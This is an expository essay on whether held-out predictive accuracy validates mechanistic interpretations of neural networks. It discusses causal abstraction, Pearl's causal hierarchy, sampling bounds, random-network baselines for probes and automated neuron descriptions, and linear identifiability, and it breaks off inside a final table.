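# Can held-out predictive accuracy validate a mechanistic interpretation of a neural network?

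## Interpretations, predictions and causal claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. An interpretation is a proposed account of which parts of a network produce some behaviour and what algorithm they carry out. Researchers often defend an interpretation by showing that it predicts what the network does on cases they did not use to build it. Its held-out accuracy is the share of those cases it predicts correctly. How strongly a high accuracy supports the interpretation depends on what it predicted and how many rival accounts would have predicted the same thing. Both are old problems in statistics and the study of cause and effect, and most of the tools for handling them come from those fields.

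### The network and the account of it

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps. It turns its input, such as a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives into a new list, using weights fixed by training. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and the positions that hold them are its units, or neurons. If h₁ is the first layer's activations, the second layer's are h₂ = f₁(h₁), and so on up to the output. A language model's output is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that networks "aren't built; they're grown". Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs fit a very large set of examples, so no engineer writes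 down the steps in between.

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation for any input. The hard part is explaining briefly what those activations do together. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits this task into identifying the algorithm (the "what") and locating it in the network (the "where").

Locating the mechanism usually starts with a circuit, a subset of units and connections from input to output that supposedly produces the behaviour. One much-cited circuit consists of attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from one word to another. Together these heads identify the indirect object of a sentence, so that the model continues "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to" with "John". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes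 this circuit in its survey of the field.

A feature is a direction or region in activation space that supposedly represents a concept, such as a language or a sentiment, but researchers use the term loosely. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe uses of the term for single neurons, directions that span many neurons, the nodes of circuits, and the outputs of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-describe activations as combinations of a few active elements.

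The algorithm is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An alignment map matches states of the network to values of these variables so that the two can be compared. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example in which the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, "same" or "different". An obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. In the paper's hand-built network, two units handle the first pair (x₁, x₂): one computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both units are zero if the objects match, and exactly one is positive if they differ. Neither unit alone encodes whether the objects match, so the alignment map for the variable "first pair is the same" checks whether the two units are equal.

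This algorithm is harder to match to a network that has learned the task from data. The three philosophers describe an earlier experiment in which a search through groups of neurons in a trained network found no match. The experimenters found one after they rotated the activation space of a hidden layer, describing it by directions instead of by neurons. So the alignment map is a substantive part of an interpretation, and investigators have to search for it, which gives them freedom in choosing it.

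### Three targets of a held-out test

"It predicts well on held-out data" can mean at least three different things, and each one serves to support a different claim.

Researchers most often test an interpretation by predicting the network's outputs. They run the proposed algorithm on new inputs, or run the circuit on them with the rest of the network removed, and count how often the result matches the full network's. Méloux and colleagues define circuit error as the fraction of inputs on which the two disagree. A low error supports the claim that the interpretation reproduces the network's behaviour, a property Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. Researchers often want it to support the further claim that the network gets its answers in the way the interpretation describes.

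A test can also target the internal activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term explanatory faithfulness for an account whose intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer, and they regard it as the real goal of the field. A more modest version is widely used for features. A person or, often, another language model writes a short description of a feature, and the score measures how well the description predicts which held-out passages activate it. Researchers cite such scores as evidence that the feature represents the concept in the description. Joshi and colleagues point out that the score shows that the description separates passages that activate the feature from those that do not, not that the feature affects the network's computation. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction between information that a network holds and information that it uses.

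The remaining target is the outside system that produced the training data. Predictions about this system usually test the network itself rather than an interpretation of it. Even if a network trained on weather records forecasts new days accurately, interpreting it would reveal the physics of the atmosphere only if the interpretation is right about the network and the network's mechanism corresponds to the one in the world. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model only as a source of hypotheses about the outside domain, because the model may rely on computations quite unlike those that generated its data. They call for experiments, new datasets or domain-specific measurements to establish whether the mechanisms correspond.

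### One function, two algorithms

Predicting a function's outputs is different from describing the mechanism that computes them, even for a function as simple as XOR. XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It can be computed as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, or as (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), which checks for either input being 1 without the other. The table lists every intermediate value.

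| a | b | a OR b | NOT (a AND b) | Output of "not both" formula | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | Output of "one without the other" formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output columns are identical, and more data would not distinguish the formulas because the table already contains all four possible inputs. The intermediate columns differ, and renaming the variables would not make them match. In the "not both" formula, the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) both produce the intermediate pair (1,1), so the first step loses the information about which input was on. In the "one without the other" formula, those two inputs produce different pairs, while (0,0) and (1,1) both produce (0,0). An actual network can be even more ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues found 85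 circuits inside one small network that had learned XOR, each of which reproduces the function perfectly.

An intervention can distinguish the two formulas. It sets a variable or an activation to a chosen value, regardless of everything upstream, and lets the rest of the computation run. In the "not both" formula, setting (a OR b) to 0 makes the output 0 on all four inputs. No intermediate variable in the other formula has this effect. If (a AND NOT b) is set to 0, the input (0,1) still yields 1 through (b AND NOT a), and if (b AND NOT a) is set to 0 instead, the input (1,0) still yields 1 through (a AND NOT b). The two formulas therefore agree on every ordinary input but predict different results under intervention.

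In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence, together with stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues apply the term to interpretations. Interpretations that the evidence does not distinguish form an equivalence class. The two XOR formulas belong to the same class when judged by outputs alone, but an investigator can distinguish them by intervening on the intermediate variables, provided the investigator knows which activations in the network correspond to those variables. Equivalence classes therefore depend on what an investigator is able to do. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. An investigator cannot tell which one is magnetised by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but can do so with a magnet.

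The source of the data also matters. An environment is a condition under which researchers collect data, such as a particular range of prompts or an experimental setting. Held-out cases normally come from the same distribution as the cases behind the interpretation (in-distribution) rather than from a different one (out-of-distribution). In the XOR example, if a is always 1 in an environment, the output equals NOT b, and the interpretation "this network negates b and ignores a" scores 100% on any number of held-out cases from that environment. In an environment where a is always 0, the same interpretation is wrong every time.

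### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. For example, a shop cannot tell from past sales figures alone what would happen if it doubled its prices, because customers would react to the new price. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) formalize the hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*.

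Joshi and colleagues apply the three levels to refusal, which is when a language model declines a harmful request. Here h denotes the activations at some layer, and y denotes whether the model refuses.

- **Association** asks whether h and y go together: does P(y | h) differ from P(y)? To find out, researchers collect prompts, note which ones the model refuses, and train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict refusal from h. If it succeeds on new prompts, refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer need not cause the refusal. Some earlier layer might register a different property of the prompt, and that property might drive both h and the refusal.
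- **Intervention** asks what happens to y when someone sets h. Pearl's notation is P(y | do(h = h′)), where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposed. If overwriting h with h′ makes the model refuse more often, then h affects refusal on the prompts in the experiment. Other routes to refusal may exist alongside it, and new kinds of prompt may behave differently.
- **Counterfactual** questions concern a single case. A user has tricked the model into answering a particular harmful prompt. Would the model have refused that very prompt if h had been different, and what would h have had to be?

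An ordinary held-out test measures how well an interpretation predicts a network's outputs from observations of the network running. Even a high score is evidence only at the level of association. Pearl argues that any machine learning system that optimises only some property of the observed data stays at that level, however clever its objective. Claims about mechanism belong to a higher level. Joshi and colleagues sorted 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half were worded in a way that could suggest a higher level than the method reached. This figure warrants some caution because they inferred each claim's level from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which may just be the field's habitual wording.

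### Where networks differ from patients and economies

In most sciences, causal inference is difficult because researchers don't know which variables influence which. In Pearl's textbook example, a third variable Z influences both X and Y. If this causal structure is correct, the effect of X on Y can be calculated from observations alone, using the formula P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z), which compares cases with the same value of Z and then averages over the values of Z. But the observations cannot confirm the structure, because the same data could arise if it left out another common cause.

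This difficulty disappears with a neural network. The architecture determines which units feed into which, the weights determine how strongly, and a researcher can set any activation to any value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, unlike those about weather, brains or economies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to the position of a physicist who knows every particle and force exactly and can move each atom at will, but still does not understand the system.

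A researcher can test a counterfactual about a neural network by running the same prompt again with one activation changed and everything else as it was, whereas a doctor cannot observe how a treated patient's illness would have progressed without the drug. Joshi and colleagues nonetheless regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable, because they need a structural model stating what stays fixed. This seems too strict for questions about raw activations, since the weights are the structural model and, once the prompt is given, no hidden influence on the output probabilities remains. The objection does apply to questions in higher-level terms. For example, "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has no answer until someone specifies which activations count as recognising harm.

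So the unknown in interpretability is which higher-level description of the network is right. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, along with others who work on causal abstraction, the theory of when one causal model is a faithful simplification of another, make "right" precise with a consistency condition. Let L be the network, H the proposed algorithm, τ the alignment map and i an intervention on the network, and let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Then H is an abstraction of L if

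τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

for every i in the agreed set of interventions. In words: interfere with the network, let it run, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms; the outcome must be the same as interfering with the algorithm directly. Practical work relaxes this to a score. The benchmark *MIB* (2025), for instance, grades a proposed algorithm by whether interventions on its variables have the same effect as interventions on the matching features of a language model, using activations copied over from runs on other inputs.

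The condition is much more demanding than agreement on outputs, but more than one description can satisfy it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit satisfies it as an interpretation of itself. That interpretation is perfectly accurate but of little use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, such as the rotation in the same-or-different task. That restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and a good match cannot by itself show that the assumption is true.

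## What a high held-out score establishes

Suppose an interpretation correctly predicts a network's output on every one of n new inputs. Let p be its true error rate, meaning the share of all inputs from the same source on which it would be wrong. If the n inputs are independent draws from that source, the chance of getting all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than e^(−pn). For an interpretation whose error rate is ln(1/d)/n or higher, that chance is at most d. A perfect test therefore supports the conclusion

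p < ln(1/d)/n

with confidence 1 − d. For 3,000 cases and 95% confidence (d = 0.05), the bound is ln(20)/3,000, or about 0.1%.

This calculation assumes that the investigator settled on the interpretation before seeing the test cases. Investigators often try many candidates on the same cases and keep the best one. A candidate with error rate p or higher gets a perfect score with probability at most e^(−pn), so the probability that at least one of K such candidates does is at most K·e^(−pn). Setting this equal to d gives a weaker bound on the error rate, ln(K/d)/n. For K = 45,543, the number of interpretations that fit a single small network in one exhaustive search, the bound for 3,000 cases rises to about 0.46%.

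Selection weakens the bound surprisingly little because the bound depends on K only through its logarithm. Using about 13,700 cases would bring the bound back to 0.1%, as would testing only the winner on 3,000 fresh ones. But K must include every candidate anyone tried on the cases used for selection, including unpublished ones.

Most interpretations make some mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate exceeds the rate observed on n held-out cases by less than √(ln(1/d)/(2n)), with confidence 1 − d. For 3,000 cases at 95% confidence, that margin is about 2.2 percentage points.

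These bounds are enough to rule out an account that only fits the examples it was based on. Anyone who has studied 50 prompts can write an account that matches the network on all 50, if necessary by listing them, but that gives no reason to expect a match on the 51st. Even an account that is wrong on only 1% of prompts has less than one chance in a trillion of predicting the network's output on 3,000 prompts without an error.

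The derivation uses only whether the prediction matched on each test case, not how the network computes its output, so any other account that makes the same predictions gets the same bound. The version for K candidates holds for all of them at once. If all 45,543 candidates pass, an investigator can be 95% confident that every one has an error rate below 0.46%, even if they describe incompatible mechanisms.

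The bound also depends on where the cases came from. If a program generates 3,000 prompts from 20 sentence templates, they are closer to 20 independent cases than to 3,000 for testing how the interpretation does on ordinary sentences.

### Scores from networks that learned nothing

A score of 99% can be trivial. If a feature is active on one passage in a hundred, the description "never active" is right 99% of the time, and the sampling bound will confirm that accuracy. Any score therefore needs a baseline, such as the score of the best rule that ignores the network's internals, or the score the same method gets when there is nothing to find.

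In a famous precedent for the second comparison, neuroscientists in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain as significant predictors of the emotional situations because it tested many small regions without correcting for their number. The same problem arises with K candidates.

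Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar artefact in a neural network. They gave BERT, an older language model, random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. The network had learned nothing, yet a probe trained on its activations could tell positive from negative sentences better than chance, including sentences outside the probe's training set. This is probably because random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can still learn to detect words like "awful" from the activations. If so, correcting for selection would not help, because the probe's predictions do generalise to new sentences.

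Their remedy is to compare a trained network with random versions of itself. The investigator applies the method to the trained network and records its score T, then randomises the weights B times and applies the same method to each random network. The p-value is

(1 + number of random networks that score T or more) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks (B = 20), the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result passes the usual 5% threshold only if the trained network scores higher than all 20.

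Méloux and colleagues ran this test on every layer of BERT, using 1,000 review sentences and 20 randomisations. Probes on the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer did they significantly beat probes on the random networks. In a similar test with parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) on 500 sentences, only the middle layers passed. Those layers seem to hold some grammatical information that random processing of the same words doesn't supply. The negative result for sentiment is less conclusive, because the test fails if even one of the 20 random networks matches the trained one by chance, and the trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers.

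### Scoring a description of a neuron

Probes start from a concept that the researcher has chosen. Researchers can also start from a neuron and ask what it responds to. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this at OpenAI, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure:

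1. Run 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 such excerpts, with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word), and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and new text without the activations, and have it predict the activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This is the description's score, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

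Neurons are inactive on most text, so a purely random sample would contain few activations to predict. The main scoring method therefore mixed five excerpts that activated the neuron strongly with five random ones. In its announcement of the work, under the same title, OpenAI reports that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

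In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether neurons activate on all and only the text that fits their descriptions, using 300 of these top-scoring descriptions. They had a language model write sentences containing words that fit each description and checked whether the neuron activated on those words. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description. On average, the neuron activated on 64% of the examples that fit its description (precision), and 50% of the examples that activated it fit the description (recall). One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300, descriptions with higher original scores did not do better on the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

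A bad description can get a top score because of the mix of excerpts used for scoring. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the mistake can only show if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%. The description has a low error rate on the distribution the test excerpts came from because that distribution contains almost none of the cases where the description fails.

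This weakness is widespread. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that most evaluations look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which measures recall and ignores precision. The paper instead uses the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the concept.

Later methods also made scoring much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replaced the token-by-token simulation with simpler tasks. In "detection", a language model is given the description and predicts which passages activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI put the cost of describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) says that this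 system and OpenAI's original dominate current practice.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses a protocol typical of recent work. GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the passages that most activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. A separate copy of the model then uses only that description to predict which of 100 passages activate the feature. Fifty of them do, at varying strengths, and the other 50 are random passages that don't. The score is the fraction classified correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, a score from 100 passages has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a feature that scores 0.90 could have a true accuracy of 0.78. Averages over many features are more precise.

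### Baselines for descriptions

Measuring the average score precisely doesn't remove the salmon problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open transformer language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

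For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and scores dropped to near chance. A high score is therefore evidence of some regularity in when a feature is active, but not that training produced the regularity. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, and they note that an earlier study of one-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

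Their examples suggest an explanation. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model is active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis lessons and medical simulators, and in an advertisement for running shoes. It responds to the word regardless of its meaning, so a description that names the word can predict the feature's activity well. The experimenters also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers handle more abstract concepts. The spread was generally lower in random networks and did not grow in this way.

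The descriptions can still be true. A feature of a random network may really be active on the word "trainers", and Heap and colleagues allow that an autoencoder may faithfully capture the simple computation such a network performs, passing on the structure of its input. The score can support a claim about what a feature responds to, but showing that the network learned a concept also requires the comparison with random weights.

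Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder without changing the network. In their mildest version, each feature's direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. Descriptions of these features scored 0.87 on average, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. In a space with over two thousand dimensions, that angle leaves plenty of room for learning, so the features were less random than the label "baseline" suggests. More severe randomisation did lower the scores. When they fixed at random which inputs each feature responds to, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

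They also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so they could check whether the autoencoders found those features. In the simplest setting, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about two-thirds of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features, and one of these matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design found 99.9% of them. Researchers would normally regard reproducing two-thirds of the variation as reasonably good, though far from perfect, and they could not have told from that score that the learned features were wrong.

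Another baseline predicts activity without using the description. OpenAI's benchmark lists each neuron's most activating passages first, so Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tests a rule that predicts activity in the first five. The rule gets a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulator, which uses the descriptions, gets 0.160. Chen then built a fairer test from natural text cut at random points, where the best rule based on position alone scores only 0.015. On this test, one scoring model reached 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among features. An open 8-billion-parameter simulator scored 0.194 and 0.019 under the same two conditions. So descriptions do contain information about when features are active, and shuffling them is an easy way to measure how much.

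### Decodable but unused

Neither an accurate description nor an accurate probe shows that the rest of the network uses the information. For example, a layer might have two activations, h₁ and h₂, with the network's output given by y = h₁. If h₂ is 1 for French prompts and 0 for all others, a probe on h₂ can tell whether a prompt is French with 100% accuracy on any number of new prompts, even though changing h₂ never changes y.

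Real networks contain information that they do not use. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and colleagues (2021) in which probes extracted properties that a network had inherited from its input representations but did not use. Joshi and colleagues mention a related problem, in which a probe finds a direction that predicts a concept accurately, but pushing activations along that direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

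OpenAI was aware of the gap. Its announcement gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or could be counting sentences. Bills and colleagues proposed a test that brings in the effect on the output. It replaces the neuron's activations with the ones GPT-4 predicted from the description and measures how far GPT-2's output probabilities shift. If D(predicted) is that shift and D(mean) is the shift from replacing the activations with the neuron's average, the score is

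1 − D(predicted)/D(mean).

A score of 1 means that the replacement left the output unchanged, and 0 means that the description did no better than the average. The test took a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation score, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy.

Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether GPT-2 XL uses these neurons to represent the concepts in their descriptions. They chose a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and found tasks that depend on them. In one task, the model completes "The year after 2023 is". They run this prompt but set a neuron's activation to the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

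Since a concept may be spread over many neurons, the experimenters swapped whole groups. They compared the highest-scoring neurons whose descriptions matched the concept with random neurons, and with the neurons whose measured activations tracked the concept most closely in the test inputs. On most tasks, the neurons with the best descriptions did about as well as random ones, and they did better only for numbers. The neurons that tracked the concept did far better than either group, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The experimenters found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

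Decoding a concept was much easier than changing the model's answer. Probes trained on neurons' activations measured how well the activations matched a description, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. A probe on one random neuron scored 0.29. A probe on 16 random neurons scored 0.69, nearly as good as the 0.73 from 16 neurons selected for having similar descriptions. So 16 random neurons were enough to decode a concept moderately well, while changing the model's answer took hundreds of well-chosen ones. The comparison is indirect, because the probes covered 300 descriptions and the swaps covered only a handful of concepts.

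Observation can help find causes. In this experiment, Huang and colleagues found their most effective neurons by observing how activation correlated with the concept. The written descriptions were a poor guide partly because many were inaccurate to begin with. The swaps showed that the correlations were the better guide.

Some newer methods include both kinds of test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write five texts that should activate a feature according to its description and five that shouldn't, then checks the feature's activations on them. For a separate output score, it artificially strengthens the feature while the model being interpreted generates text, and compares the result with text generated while random control features are strengthened instead.

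The random controls matter because interventions can also succeed when the interpretation behind them is wrong. Korznikov and colleagues tried to edit facts in a language model by swapping autoencoder features between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French. Their mildly randomised autoencoder scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72. Completely random directions still scored around 0.6. The procedure trains a filter to choose which features to swap from a dictionary of tens of thousands, so some combination is likely to work whether or not the network uses those directions as units.

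## What equal predictions leave undetermined

Two causal models can agree about everything anyone could observe and still disagree about the result of an experiment. In model A, X causes Y. X has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and

Y = 0.8X + noise,

where the noise is normal, independent of X, and has variance 0.36. Model B reverses the arrow: Y has a standard normal distribution, and X = 0.8Y + noise, again with variance 0.36.

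In model A, the variance of Y is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.8. The same calculation for model B gives X a variance of 1 and the same covariance with Y. Means, variances and covariances completely determine the distribution of jointly normal variables, so the two models have exactly the same joint distribution. Every possible data set is therefore equally probable under both, and collecting more data would never favour either one.

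If we observe X = 2, the expected value of Y is 1.6 under either model. If we instead set X to 2, the expected value of Y is still 1.6 in model A, but it stays at 0 in model B because the intervention replaces the equation for X without changing Y.

The tie depends on X and the noise in model A being normally distributed. If they were uniform instead, the data points would fill a parallelogram, and no model of the form X = bY + independent noise could reproduce that shape. In 2006 Shimizu and colleagues used this kind of asymmetry to build a method for finding causal directions. But the method must assume that the true relationship is linear, because a nonlinear model in which Y causes X can also reproduce the parallelogram.

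### Which arrows observation can settle

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, in which case any distribution that fits one also fits the other. X → Y and Y → X are equivalent because neither implies any independence. With three variables, observation can separate some graphs but not others:

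- X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y are all equivalent. In each of them X and Y are related, but the relationship disappears among cases with the same value of Z.
- X → Z ← Y is not equivalent to any of those. Here X and Y are unrelated overall but become related among cases with the same value of Z. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated faults, but if a car won't start and its tank is full, a flat battery becomes more likely.

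Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, which are places where two unconnected variables both influence a third. If every pair of variables is connected, there are no colliders, and observation cannot determine the direction of any arrow. Ten fully connected variables have 3,628,800 possible graphs, one for each ordering, all equivalent. Data from several environments can rule out some of these graphs.

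The direction of influence between units in a neural network is known, so this ambiguity mostly concerns the system that produced the data. A network trained to predict Y from X would learn to multiply X by 0.8 under either model, with the same held-out error. An interpretation that described this multiplication would be correct about the network but would not show whether X causes Y.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

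Bareinboim and colleagues proved that ties like this are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns structural causal models, in which a rule computes each variable from other variables and from random outside influences. The original theorem covers models with finitely many variables that each take finitely many values. This excludes the normally distributed example above but includes a binary version of it. Suppose X is a fair coin and Y copies X 90% of the time in one model, while Y is the fair coin and X is the copy in another. The joint distributions are identical, but setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.9 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

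For a given model, the level of intervention collapses to the level of association if every model with the same observational distribution also gives the same effects for all interventions. Passive data would then be enough to answer every question about interventions. According to the theorem, the models for which this happens have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution over the possibilities would almost surely not be one of them. The same holds one level up, where knowing the effects of all interventions almost never determines all counterfactuals.

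Without a collapse, observational data leave at least one question about interventions open, but they may still determine the answers to others. The definition compares a model with every possible rival, including rivals whose causal graphs have different arrows. An investigator who already knows the graph can discard most of these rivals, which is why the adjustment formula for a known common cause Z works.

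A researcher who has a network's weights but scores an interpretation only on its ordinary runs is in much the same position as someone watching X and Y.

### When equal outputs fix the last layer

The outputs of many networks nevertheless reveal a surprising amount about one part of their internals. In these networks the probability of output y given input x is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

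where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Here f(x) is the list of M activations in the last layer, its representation of the input, and g(y) is a list of M learned numbers for each possible output, its label vector. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the output's score, or logit. Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, as do most image classifiers.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, present a unified version of a theorem that several groups had proved earlier. Suppose that two such networks, with M activations each, give exactly the same probability to every output for every input, and that one of them satisfies a condition called diversity. Then there is an invertible matrix A such that

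f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x.

In other words, the last layers of the two networks are the same up to an invertible linear map. This is called linear identifiability.

Diversity means that the network uses all M dimensions. There must be M + 1 outputs y₀, …, y_M for which the differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and M + 1 inputs for which the corresponding differences in f are linearly independent. This requires more possible outputs than dimensions. GPT-2 has enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and representations of roughly a thousand dimensions, but a classifier with ten classes and 500 dimensions can't satisfy diversity.

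The proof is short. Dividing the probabilities of two outputs cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves

log p(yᵢ | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(yᵢ) − g(y₀)).

The left side depends only on the output probabilities, so it is the same for both networks. The right side is a linear measurement of f(x). The diversity condition guarantees M independent measurements, enough to recover the M numbers in f(x). Since both networks give the same measurements, each network's representation is a linear function of the other's.

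The argument fails without diversity. If the differences between label vectors all lie in a plane of a three-dimensional space, the direction perpendicular to that plane never affects the output probabilities, and the network could store anything there. The activation that tracked French prompts without affecting the output was an example.

Even with diversity, equal predictions don't determine the matrix A. Doubling every f(x) and halving every g(y) leaves all the dot products unchanged, and any invertible linear change to f can be cancelled by a matching change to g. So we cannot tell from output probabilities what a single neuron in the last layer represents, or how far apart two representations are. Output probabilities do determine which concepts a linear probe can read from that layer. If two networks make equal predictions and a probe can decode sentiment from one network's last layer,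 another probe can decode it equally well from the other's.

### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

Separately trained networks never produce exactly the same probabilities. Researchers usually measure the difference with the KL divergence, the expected loss in log score from predicting with one distribution when another is true:

KL(p, p′) = Σ p(y | x) [log p(y | x) − log p′(y | x)], averaged over inputs.

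KL divergence weights each output by its probability, but the proof of linear identifiability uses the log-probabilities of unlikely outputs as much as those of likely ones. Suppose one network gives a word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion. The log-probabilities differ by about 14, which is a large change in a value the proof uses, but this adds only about 0.00001 to the KL divergence.

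Nielsen and colleagues built a counterexample from this weakness, and a version with four labels is easy to check by hand. In this version, the last layer has two dimensions and every label vector has length ρ. The first network places the label vectors at 90-degree intervals around a circle, in the order cat, dog, truck, ship. Each image's representation has length 1 and points in the direction of its label vector. The second network swaps the positions of the dog and truck labels and moves the representations of dog and truck images with them.

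Both networks choose the right label for every image. With ρ = 10, each gives that label a probability of about 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.00045. With ρ = 20, the divergence is about 0.00000004. The representations don't depend on ρ, and no linear map turns one network's representations into the other's. Linear maps send opposite vectors to opposite vectors, but cats and trucks point in opposite directions in the first network and are at right angles in the second. A researcher who studied the first network might conclude that it represents cats as the opposite of trucks, while one who studied the second would find that cats are the opposite of dogs.

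The general theorem applies to two or more dimensions, provided there are more labels than dimensions. However small a KL divergence is required, some pair of networks achieves it with representations that are far from linearly related. Two networks can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect log score on the data and still have dissimilar representations.

The researchers checked this numerically by building such a pair and lengthening the label vectors. They compared the representations by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if an invertible linear map turns one set into the other and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

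| Length of label vectors (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
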